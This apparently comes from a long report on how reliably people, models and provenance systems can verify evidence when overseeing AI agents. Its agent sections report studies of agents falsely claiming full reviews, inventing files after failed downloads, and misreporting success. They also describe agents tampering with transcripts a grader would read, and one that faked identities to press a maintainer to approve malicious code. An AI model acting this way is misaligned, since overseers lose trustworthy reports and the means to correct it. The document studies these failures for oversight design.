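The overall 64.8% conceals large differences between generators. People caught nearly all the fakes from the weakest generator but only about half of those from the two strongest, which is no better than guessing. If a picture is equally likely to be genuine or to come from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, and a participant says it is real, the likelihood ratio is 0.642/0.515, or about 1.25, so an overseer should be 55% confident that it is genuine. If any fake would have come from Qwen-Image-Plus instead, the same answer should make her 90% confident. She will seldom know which generator a forger had, but a sensible forger would use a strong one.

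The models labeled none of the 200 real photographs synthetic, though a false-alarm rate of 1% could easily have gone unnoticed in a sample that small. They missed nearly every fake from the strongest generator, and even the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, caught only 14% of those. An overseer should therefore take it seriously when one of these models labels a picture fake, but she learns almost nothing when it labels one real. Three programs built to detect AI images did worse. The best caught 9.2% of all the fakes, and one caught none.

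People had particular trouble with receipts. They rejected 51% of the real ones, often because of creases and warped edges that real receipts commonly have. They were more trusting of pictures of broken electronics and missed 43% of the fakes. Taking longer did not seem to help. The fastest fifth of answers were right 72% of the time and the slowest fifth 61%, probably because people spent longest on the pictures they couldn't resolve. Confidence was a more useful sign of accuracy. People were right 82% of the time when completely certain and about 30% of the time at the second-lowest of seven confidence levels. GPT-5.1 showed the opposite pattern and was right 65% of the time at level five and 29% at level seven.

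The generators date from around the end of 2025, and Wu and colleagues list newer ones, including GPT Image 2.5 and Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro, so the exact rates are already out of date. The gap between weak and strong generators gives little reason to expect people to do better with the newer ones.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Two weak checks can combine into a reasonably good one if they fail on different pictures. To find out whether people and models did, the researchers recorded which pictures each judge got right and correlated the results. A correlation of 1 would mean two judges were right and wrong on exactly the same pictures, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation was 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model, and 0.66 to 0.84 between the models, although three different companies had built them.

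The models often missed the same fakes, which makes a second model much less useful than it would be if their errors were independent. The average model missed 56% of the fakes, so four independent models would all miss the same fake about 10% of the time (0.56⁴). These four all missed 38.8% of them. An overseer who collects four verdicts of "real" therefore has little more evidence than one verdict would give, as when two agents running on the same substrate confirm each other.

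People's written reasons may explain why their errors differ from the models'. One fake showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. All four models classified it as real with high confidence, citing features such as texture and lighting. A participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way. People drew on this kind of everyday experience in about one in five of their reasons, and the models almost never did.

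Most people were right and most models wrong on 18.8% of the pictures, and the reverse was true on 10.4%. Both groups were wrong on 15.2%. These figures are encouraging, but they overstate what a combined check would achieve, because someone has to decide which judgment to accept when a person and a model disagree. That decision is easy when the model labels a picture fake but hard when only the person does, since people also call 36% of genuine photographs fake.

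The person should also answer before seeing the model's verdict. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) notes that misleading model outputs can push people towards wrong decisions. The person and the model would then start to make the same mistakes. For much the same reason, a witness should write his statement before reading the log.

### Voices, video and live calls

Earlier research had found that people were bad at telling genuine media from synthetic media. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers, which had 86,155 participants in total. Their accuracy was 55.5% overall and 62% for audio, according to Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026). *Unmasking Illusions* (2024) describes another study from that period, which tested 3,002 people in three countries on audio, images and text. They often did no better than chance,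 and tended to think that people had made the AI-generated items.

Müller and Choong ran an online listening game in which 1,768 people judged 35,532 clips, and compared the results with those of a similar game from 2021. Accuracy on fake speech barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. They conclude that listeners have become more suspicious of genuine recordings. That is plausible, but the players chose to take part and the clips differed between the two games, so some of the fall may have another cause.

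The steady detection rate for fakes offers limited reassurance because many of the 138 speech systems in the newer game were old or easy to spot. Listeners caught only 61.3% of clips from commercial systems, which fraudsters can most easily buy. When a clip is either a real voice or the output of a commercial system, a listener's verdict of "real" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, which raises the probability that the voice is real from 50% to 62%. An automated detector scored 94.5% in the same game, far better than the image detectors did on SLED-1400, but such detectors often fail on speech systems that were not in their training data.

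Recognising a voice is also a different task from noticing that it is artificial, as *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) points out. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested both. Listeners thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time, but identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. This supports Capra's objection to the ruling in *Burnley*, where the court relied partly on a listener who knew the defendant's voice.

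Results for video vary with how the fake was made. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 AI-generated ones. Viewers recognised 79% of the clips animated from a still image as AI-generated, but only 43% of those generated from a text description. They judged 64% of the real clips to be real, and often mistook genuine scenes of nature for AI. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) is a much larger study of crisis footage, in which three reviewers judged each of 17,850 clips. They were right in 60.3% of judgments on generated video and 71.9% on real video, with "uncertain" counted as a wrong answer.

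The listeners and viewers in these studies judged recorded clips. On a live call, the overseer can also test what the caller knows, but the caller can rush her, and she may not think to test him. Müller and Choong cite a $25 million theft in which a finance worker paid out after a video call with a deepfake of the chief financial officer. Detection rates for clips don't measure how often people, suspicious or not, would catch such a caller.

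### Training, expertise and familiarity

A short lesson can help people detect synthetic faces. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary participants and super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Without training, super-recognisers caught 41% of synthetic faces and ordinary participants caught about 30%. Other participants from both groups first had about five minutes of training, in which the researchers pointed out flaws such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth and gave feedback on practice examples. Training helped both groups by similar amounts. It took super-recognisers above chance, but ordinary participants had started below it.

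The faces came from StyleGAN3, an older kind of generator, and learning to spot odd teeth helps only while generators still produce them. People usually remain unreliable even after they improve. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) reported an average accuracy of 62.2% across experiments that tried to improve detection of deepfake faces. For voices, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain activity but not their accuracy. In Müller and Choong's game, players' accuracy rose from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after fifteen, and then stopped improving. Some of that rise may have come from weaker players giving up.

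Kramer, Jones and colleagues explain in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025) that knowing a face could help or hinder a viewer in spotting a fake. The viewer might notice small errors, but might also excuse them, having learned that the same face looks different from one photograph to the next. The researchers first tested faces of people who do not exist, made with ChatGPT. Participants judged 80% of these to be real, compared with 62% of real photographs, so a verdict of "real" was, if anything, slight evidence that the face was fake. Viewers couldn't tell synthetic pictures of celebrities from photographs either.

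In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes*, a study of manipulated video by Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026), participants accepted 27% of the fakes overall and 32% of those showing familiar people, but identified human look-alikes 95% of the time. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) found that people who knew a university professor correctly recognised a clone of the professor's voice in only 37% of cases. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, which tested unfamiliar voices, suggests that people may be harder to fool with a clone of a partner or close friend, whom they know better than a professor or celebrity. It would be unwise to rely on that advantage when the voice is that of a colleague from another department.

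Recognising public details of a place is weak evidence that an image is genuine. Wu and colleagues note that some generators now search the web for reference material, so a picture of an event that never happened can include an accurate street sign or company logo. Private details are better evidence, as with the room and tattoo in *Amyda*. An engineer who knows that a cabinet was dented on Tuesday could reject a later image that lacks the dent, even if it would fool a stranger. This check fails if the forger started from a photograph taken after the dent appeared.

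### Judging a file without its surroundings

The participants in SLED-1400 did not know the scene, could not visit it, had nobody to question and could not zoom in. The experiment therefore measures how much a stranger can learn from the picture alone. Its 64.8% figure is not an estimate of accuracy for an overseer who can open the restored table and compare it with the screenshot. She might do far better, depending on what she can check, but these experiments do not test that. They also do not test how she would perform under pressure from a manager, or against a forger who knows what she will look for.

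Half the pictures each participant saw were fake, which is probably a far higher share than an overseer would see. If only 100 of 10,000 screenshots were fake, a reviewer who performed like the average participant would flag about 65 of the fakes and more than 3,500 genuine screenshots. Fewer than one in fifty of the flagged screenshots would be fake, so a company that asked staff to report every suspicious image would mostly be investigating honest people. This is one reason to consider signed provenance as an alternative to detection.

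A fake may still influence people who correctly identify it. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), researchers warned participants that a video was fake and then asked whether the person in it was guilty. Most relied on the video's content, including people who said they believed the warning. The researchers could not rule out that their framing of the task encouraged this. Even so, a reviewer who has watched a fabricated clip of the colleague skipping the test is probably no longer the best person to judge whether he skipped it.

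### Calling a genuine recording fake

If people doubt a third of genuine photographs, someone caught by a genuine one can claim it is fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments, with over 15,000 American adults, on how well this defence works. Participants read about or watched one of four real scandals, in which a former politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. A control group saw no reply from the politician. The others saw a reply written by the researchers, in which he either claimed that the story was false and that nobody can know what is true any more, or blamed his opponents for it.

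When the scandal was reported in text, both false claims raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, including among supporters of the other party. In the first experiment, 44% of those who saw no reply said they would not support him, compared with 32–34% of those who saw a denial. It is less clear whether people believed the denial. Most of the experiments found no effect on belief in the scandal, but the last one asked more directly whether the politician had said the words, and belief fell from 44% to about 35%.

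The false claims mostly failed against video. Only one of four comparisons with silence showed a gain, when the politician blamed his opponents in November 2022, just after an election. The wording may have contributed to the difference between video and text, since the politician called the video a deepfake but only denied that the text was true.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) got a different result in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany a genuine video of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, with an allegation that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim were more inclined to think the video was manipulated, and they rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 among those who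 read the apology.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. An apology confirms that the video is genuine, so Grohmann and colleagues can't show whether the lie helped the politician or the confession hurt him. Schiff and colleagues compared denials of video only with silence. The German participants also didn't know the politicians, were mostly students, and had lived through at least another year of publicity about deepfakes. Video seems to have given some protection against false denials in 2021 and 2022, but that protection may have weakened.

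Logs and agents' reports are text, so the American results for text, which are the more worrying half, are probably more relevant to oversight. Offices differ from politics, however, because an overseer has to act on what happened rather than decide whether she likes someone. A denial can still help the person making it even if the overseer doesn't believe it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) points out that in international criminal trials an unfounded deepfake claim can delay the case and force the parties to pay for experts.

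In a further experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking could eliminate the liar's gains. If the contractor says that a screenshot of missing orders is AI-generated, the overseer can check the claim by opening the table herself, provided nobody has changed it since the screenshot was taken.

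## Studies of AI agents' reports about their own work

A person can settle an argument about one screenshot by opening the table, but an agent's report often covers far more than a person has time to open. Suppose the head of operations asks the agent to review all 200 restored tables, and it replies that it checked every one and found no problems. She can't tell from the wording whether this is true. Researchers measure how often such reports are false by comparing them with a *transcript*, the record that the software around a model keeps of each command the model issued and its result.

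### Reviews that skip files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested agents on OverclaimBench, a benchmark of five tasks. In the two document tasks, the agent turns a software team's backlog into a planning brief or vets a collection of mathematical proofs. The other three tasks involve code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of infrastructure settings, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready to ship. Agents could finish the work, because each task's files fit within every model's context window and the researchers did not break any tools. The prompt asks the agent to say how it scoped its review and does not push it to exaggerate.

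Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs. The eight commercial models ran in their makers' command-line products, as they would for a paying customer.

To decide whether an agent had looked at a file, the researchers checked whether a tool call had returned at least one line that appears only in that file. If so, the file counts as *touched*. Lines returned to a *subagent* (a second agent to which the first delegates part of the job) also count, but seeing the file's name does not. A program checks this from the transcript without AI judgment. The rule is generous, since one line of a 500-line file is enough. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs.

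An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then classified what the agent had told the user in those incomplete runs. The judge received the agent's final message, any report the agent had saved, and the list of touched and untouched files, but not the transcript, so it had to judge only what the agent had said about its coverage.

| Result | Runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
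| Touched every file | 366 | | 32% |
| Falsely claimed a full review | 409 | 52.8% | 58% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% | 42% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% | 77% |

Smyth and colleagues call an incomplete run *misleading* if the model's report makes a false claim or omits the gap, and 80.4% of incomplete runs were misleading. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The mix of false claims and omissions also varied by model. Grok-4.6's reports made an explicit false claim in only 10% of its incomplete runs but omitted the gap in another 66%. In a further experiment with six Claude and GPT models, the more capable models in each family were no more likely to disclose a gap.

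These counts imply that an agent's claim of a full review would be right at most 47% of the time, because even if all 366 agents that touched every file made that claim, there would also be 409 false claims. The claim's likelihood ratio would be at most 1/0.528, or about 1.9, the same as for the log that the agent in the backup example could edit.

The researchers had planted one to four defects in each task. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. This ratio combines tasks of unequal difficulty, so it does not precisely measure the harm done by skipping files. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to spot it, and less than 2% of the time when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap warned their users but missed the most defects, partly because admissions were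 common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to find.

Telling the agent to divide the tables among subagents might help the head of operations get a complete review, but the report on an incomplete one could still be misleading. In the experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in half of 1,200 runs and banned them in the other half. Requiring them generally increased the share of runs that touched every file. But when a review was still incomplete, the final report misled the user in 83–100% of cases, depending on the model. This may be because the main agent often has only its subagents' reports to rely on. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

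The researchers made the file collections large and scattered because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, and they developed the tasks mostly by testing them on Claude Opus. The percentages therefore describe long, tedious reviews and should not be applied to agent work in general. They may still apply to a review of 200 database tables, which is also long and tedious.

### Reports from ordinary coding work

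For everyday work, the best evidence comes from SWE-chat, a collection of logged conversations between developers and coding agents in public software projects. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat and checked each against the record of what the agent had done. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record supported. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of those. The developers had chosen to publish their logs, so the rate inside private companies could be higher or lower.

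To learn what kinds of false claims agents make, the researchers examined a separate set of 339 claims that an agent had corrected or admitted were false after a user challenged it. Overstated success was the most common kind, at 69.3%. Users probably notice a feature that doesn't work sooner than a wrong explanation of why it broke, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all false claims.

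In one of these conversations, a user's server was failing with errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and saw the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only after the user challenged it. The routine was discarding every block of database commands because each began with a comment.

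The agent had made the edit it described, and an independent log would have confirmed this. An overseer who compared the log with the report could easily have concluded that the tables now existed. The user learned that they did not by restarting the server and observing the result.

Some agents had evidence of a real success, but not of the success they reported. Another agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the code to the wrong repository, so the proposed change that the user wanted updated stayed as it was. A third agent reported that a live service was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check that described an older version.

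Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 coding-agent sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. Using a language model, they found 16,118 places where a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early. This percentage is a share of the problems developers raised, not of sessions.

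Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers raised fewer problems per message, but agents' false reports about their work made up a growing share of those problems. This is only weak evidence that agents improved faster at coding than at describing what they had done. False reports were more common with command-line agents, which became a larger part of the data over time, and the increase was not statistically significant when command-line and editor sessions were analyzed separately.

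Only 9.33% of cases had a resolution that was visible in the conversation. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself. The method exaggerates this contrast because it counts a problem only if the developer objected to something. It also misses every false report that the developer believed.

### Invented files and misplaced numbers

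*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested what agents do when they can't complete a task, whereas the agents in OverclaimBench could have done what they were asked. The researchers gave 11 models 200 tasks with a built-in obstacle, such as a broken file reader or a nonexistent document that the agent was asked to download. Nobody told the agents to lie or put them under any special pressure.

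When the file reader was broken, the models on average answered without mentioning the fault in 62.5% of tasks. When the document did not exist, they created a file with invented contents and passed it off as the real one in 45% of tasks. In the worst transcripts, an agent wrote a document, such as a medical record, saved it under the name the user had asked for, and then analysed it as if it had been downloaded.

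An invented file can pass a careless firsthand check. An overseer who opened the folder would see that the file existed and had the right name and plausible contents. She would discover the fabrication only by comparing the file with something the agent had not supplied, as she did when she looked up an order she had taken herself.

The researchers took three of the agents that hid failures most often and told them not to guess and to report anything that went wrong. The share of tasks in which these agents hid a failure fell from 64–83% to 25–50%, which is still too high. It also helped when the researchers stopped requiring an answer in a fixed format. A company form that offers the agent only "passed" and "failed" may therefore encourage false reports, and adding "could not run" would be easy.

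Guo and colleagues tested models from 2025, but newer models have also fabricated information. In September 2026 OpenAI published reports on six incidents found during training or evaluation, including cases of models hiding mistakes and fabricating data. The company cautioned that individual cases do not show how often this happens, according to IANS's *OpenAI to publish reports on unauthorised AI behaviour as models hide mistakes* (2026).

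Some of the worst results come from agents that do research and write papers about it. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which about 80% of the inspected cases had fabricated or invalidated experimental results. They also analysed a newer benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on fifteen open problems. An AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers on integrity. The pass rate depends heavily on the judge, since a second judge passed twice as many as the first in a sample of 30.

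Their more useful finding came from labelling 256 numbers in 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. Between 87% and 95% of these misplaced numbers would have passed the obvious check, which is to search the files for the number. If the agent reports "0 errors" and the head of operations finds "0 errors" in the log, she still needs to check that the line describes last night's restore and not Thursday's rehearsal.

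Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that also checks whether the words around a number match its supposed source. Human labellers agreed with the program on 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of the numbers, and most of those it could not verify turned out to be sound. A failed match therefore gives an overseer reason to look further but doesn't prove that the report is false.

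### False reports and lies

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, call a report dishonest only if it contradicts what the system itself judged to be true when it made the report, so a false report is not necessarily dishonest. In their example, an agent runs a set of tests, and the log shows that one failed. The model notes the failure in its reasoning just before reporting, then tells the user that every test passed. If the reasoning reflects what the model judged to be true, the report is dishonest. Without the reasoning, the log would still prove that the report is false, but not whether it is dishonest.

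Most of the evidence above shows that agents' reports were false, not that the agents intended to deceive. Smyth and colleagues deliberately defined overclaiming in a way that requires no inference about intent. Guo and colleagues use the word "deception", but their formal definition requires only that the final report make the task look more successful than it was, so an agent that misread an error message could meet it. Some of their transcripts look worse than a misreading. In one, the agent's own search printed that it had found no dose for a drug, and the agent then stated a specific dose.

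The head of operations doesn't need to settle this before she tells the sales staff to wait. It matters more to whoever has to fix the agent. Xiao and colleagues point out that the software around a model may drop a failed result before the model writes its report, and the model then faithfully reports a mistaken belief. An engineer could fix that by keeping the result in the model's context. If the result was in the model's context and the model contradicted it anyway, the fault more likely lies in how the developer trained the model.

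### Training that rewards looking finished

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader (a person, another model or an automated test) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. A grader that reads only the final report can't check it against the work, so it may score a true "I checked 140 of the 200 tables" lower than a false "I checked all 200". Training will then discourage the model from disclosing unfinished work, which is what an overseer most needs to know about.

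Suppose a grader gives 1 point to a review that looks complete, 0.6 to one that admits a gap, and 0 to one it catches making a false claim. If the grader catches a fraction *q* of false claims, an agent that stopped early scores 1 − *q* on average by claiming to have finished and 0.6 by admitting that it did not. The false claim therefore scores better on average if the grader catches less than 40% of such claims. The agent doesn't need to calculate this, because training selects whichever behaviour scored better.

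Smyth and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Wen and colleagues that training on human feedback can make models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in correctness. In 2025 OpenAI said its o3 model had made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure.

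Training against deception seems to have helped in some situations but not others. In the study by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5, which had received such training, often invented a file when the document did not exist, but always labelled it as synthetic. Yet it did not mention a broken file reader in 62.5% of tasks, the same as the average for all the models. The later GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Nobody ran the same models without the honesty training, so they might have done worse without it.

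Automated graders can be fooled too. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicted what software tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate.

Smyth and colleagues also suggest a more innocent explanation. If the training tasks were easy enough that models always did what they reported, training would never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference would appear only later, on longer and duller jobs. They tested neither explanation. Under either one, a sensible remedy is to have the grader compare the report with trustworthy evidence of what the agent did. A person who approves reports without looking at the work is a poor safeguard, and training on those approvals may also teach the next model which reports get approved.

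### Transcripts, witnesses and outcomes

These results are a problem for basing oversight on human witnesses alone. A program found the files skipped in the 1,140 OverclaimBench runs by reading transcripts. Nobody watched the runs, and a person at the screen would almost certainly have done worse than the program. An observer would have had to notice that the agent never opened table 143 while text scrolled past too fast to read. In attention experiments, people often miss a person in a gorilla suit in plain view, so an observer is unlikely to notice a missing line. With a complete log, the overseer can search for the table's name and find that it isn't there.

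A transcript also makes it easier to check a report automatically. Yang and colleagues built a detector that gives a language model the report, the transcript and guidance on common kinds of false claim. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught only 60% when simply asked to find them. The researchers warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors. Its results were still far better than those of AI models trying to spot the best fake photographs, probably because the detector could compare the report with a separate record.

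The transcripts were useful because the agent wrote only the report. That separation can fail. Besides the omissions that Dai and colleagues found, Smyth and colleagues cite an incident in which agents that expected a grader to read their transcripts tampered with dozens of them. The overseer therefore needs an independent log, and cryptographically sealing the transcript afterwards would not replace one.

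Even a perfect log can't answer every question she might have about the restore.

| Question | Best evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent open all 200 tables? | An independent log | It can show that an action is missing |
| Did the test run after the last change? | An independent log | It records the order and time of each step |
| Are Friday's orders in the table? | Opening the table and comparing it with memory or paper | A log of commands need not show what the table contains |
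| Can the sales staff take an order? | Taking a test order | Every step can succeed and the system still fail |
| Did the agent change the right screen? | The person who asked for the change | Only that person knows for certain which screen they meant |

The last row comes from a case in SWE-chat. A user wanted an error message to appear on a particular card in the interface. The agent edited a different list and reported that the message would now show on the card. The log of the edit was accurate, but it could not show whether the edit affected the card the user meant.

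An outcome check does not always need a person. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) re-examined 84 runs that a benchmark had recorded as passes. They re-ran the benchmark's own grading program on the saved output, traced where the answers came from, compared the agent's claims with the result and repeated each task five times. Only 19 of the 84 passes (22.6%) survived all four checks. The researchers also rejected passes that they could not re-grade, so not all of the other 65 were failures. In some cases, though, the grading program gave the saved output a score of zero.

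The repeated runs also show a limit of firsthand observation. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of the tasks did not get the same result (pass, partial or fail) in all five runs. Someone who watches an agent succeed once can truthfully say that it worked, but this is weak evidence that it will work again. That hardly matters for a table the agent has already restored, because the orders stay in the table, but it matters a good deal if the company wants to let the agent handle every restore from now on.

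In other cases an outcome check can't replace the log. If the agent says it reviewed 200 tables and found nothing wrong, the sales system may run well whether the agent opened all of them or only fifty. Any faults the agent missed may not appear for months. The head of operations could have someone else review the tables, but she would still need the log to find out which ones the agent opened.

A program could have restarted the server with the missing tables and reported the errors as well as the user did. The user's contribution was to test what mattered, on the real server, and to refuse to accept the agent's answer. People can do this reliably when the result is easy to see and they know what it should look like. They are much less useful as witnesses to thousands of quick steps inside a computer.

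### When the person vouching may not exist

If the head of operations can't check the work herself, she might look for other people who have. In its August 2026 *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described a case in which that would have been risky. During a cybersecurity test, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented online identities and used them to press one of the project's human maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

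AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and urged caution in interpreting the incident. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters, and some of the task instructions were faulty. It can't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other conditions. Stokel-Walker quotes two reactions in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said that people had asked a system to hack and it had hacked, and that talk of it "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought people should take the incident extremely seriously because models from several developers have behaved in similar ways.

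Whichever of them is right, an overseer can conclude that a remote "person" who vouches for an agent's work may not exist. Three accounts that praise a change may all belong to the agent that wrote it, in which case their agreement adds nothing to the agent's own report. However expert an account's owner claims to be, the chance of an impostor limits how much weight its approval deserves. Before counting the account as a witness, the overseer has to confirm, through a channel the agent can't control, that a person is behind it.

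## Deployed provenance systems: what a signature on a file proves

People are poor judges of whether a picture is genuine, and an overseer may not know whether a person sent it. A file with a signed history would help with the first problem and sometimes the second. Camera makers, phone makers and AI companies now produce such files, most of them using Content Credentials. The coalition behind the standard describes itself as a joint effort of more than 300 organisations, institutions and individuals (C2PA, 2025).

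### How Content Credentials work

Suppose the colleague who stayed late notices a red fault light on the backup server, photographs it with a camera that supports Content Credentials, and sends the file to the head of operations. Five things happen after he takes the photo and before she sees it.

1. The camera runs the picture's data through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one pixel produces a different fingerprint.
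2. The camera writes *assertions*, which are statements about the file. The standard lists 20 kinds and requires two of them. One states what the signer did to the file, such as creating or editing it. The other, the *hard binding*, ties the statements to the picture by means of the fingerprint.
3. The camera gathers the assertions into a *claim* and signs it with a private key.
4. It attaches a certificate that vouches for the key. If it is online, it can also get a signed time stamp from an outside service, which shows that the file existed by then.
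5. The head of operations opens the file in a checking program. The program recomputes the fingerprint, verifies the signature and looks up whether the certificate leads back to an issuer on C2PA's trust list.

Goedecke explains that a camera maker can vouch for millions of cameras by signing each one's certificate with its own well-known key. If the colleague then crops the picture in Photoshop, the program keeps the camera's statement and adds its own, signed with a key that Adobe vouches for. When ChatGPT makes an image, it signs a statement saying so. A synthetic picture can therefore have a valid credential, so the head of operations has to read the credential as well as check that it is valid.

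### What a valid signature establishes

A successful check shows that this key signed these bytes and these assertions, and that neither has changed since. C2PA says its credentials can show whether the provenance information is well formed, free from tampering and signed by someone on the trust list, but not whether it is true. Its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, presents the assertions as signals to help a person decide how far to trust a file.

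| What she wants to know | What a valid signature contributes |
|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the file since the camera signed it? | It settles this |
| Did a certified camera sign it? | It settles this, unless someone has stolen or misused the key |
| Did the colleague photograph a server, or a picture of one? | Nothing, unless the camera also checks for depth |
| Is it the company's own backup server? | Nothing |
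| Did the fault cause the orders to disappear? | Nothing |

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinctions in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a September review of ways to trace where a picture or video came from. They recommend judging each method by the specific claim it can support. In one example, a newsroom receives a viral video, and evidence about the device that recorded it supports its origin but doesn't settle whether the caption is accurate. They also point out that a signed history can be authentic and still omit the event that matters. An editing program could remove the red light, declare only a crop, and still produce a valid signature.

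The signature still makes forgery harder. A forger has to misuse a certified device or stage a scene in front of one, rather than generate a picture for a few cents. That is a real improvement over asking people to spot fakes by eye.

Apple's Reference Image, launched with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026, moves signing closer to the moment of capture. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) describes how it works. Each camera sensor generates its own key pair in the factory and never releases the private key. In a special mode, the sensor signs the raw data and the earliest time it could have taken the picture, before any software can alter the data. The phone's security chip signs details such as the zoom, and a second time stamp soon afterwards sets the latest possible time. If the owner wants a viewable picture, Apple's servers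 check the signatures, process the data as little as possible and sign the result.

The owner ends up with an ordinary photograph and a reference copy. The copy would help the engineer whose phone sharpens a blurred digit into the wrong one, because it would still show the blur. Gregory has spent years building similar tools with the human rights group WITNESS, and Apple briefed him before the launch. He calls this the most reliable approach to capture so far.

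Signing a photo at the sensor does not prevent someone from photographing a screen. Developers raised this problem soon after the launch, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), and Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud checks look for it. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* advertises a check that the subject was three-dimensional rather than an image on a display.

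That check may be of little use to someone overseeing an AI agent. The colleague's most valuable photograph might be of the test window, which is a flat image on a display, so a genuine photograph of it would presumably fail the check. And if the agent had printed false output in the window, even the best sensor would record that output accurately.

### Nikon's revoked certificates

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera through a software update on 27 August 2025. A photographer, Adam Horshack, found a flaw that let the camera sign images it had not taken, and Nikon confirmed it within about a week of the update. Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

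Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued. Nikon told customers that they could no longer use the credentials on their existing pictures as proof of provenance, so honest photographers lost their proof too. Jia and colleagues argue that a revoked key does not have to discredit every earlier file, but that helps only when people can tell which files predate the problem, and Nikon's flaw had been there since the launch.

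Revocation also works only if the program verifying the file checks for it. Horshack found that the available tools did not check by default and kept accepting his image of a pug flying a plane. When he made them check, they rejected it. PetaPixel described this part of the problem as outside Nikon's control, because other people write the tools. Almost any viewer would have known at a glance that the pug was not flying the plane, so a person did better than the cryptography here, but a fake screenshot of a test window would offer no such clue.

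### Where credentials exist and where they get lost

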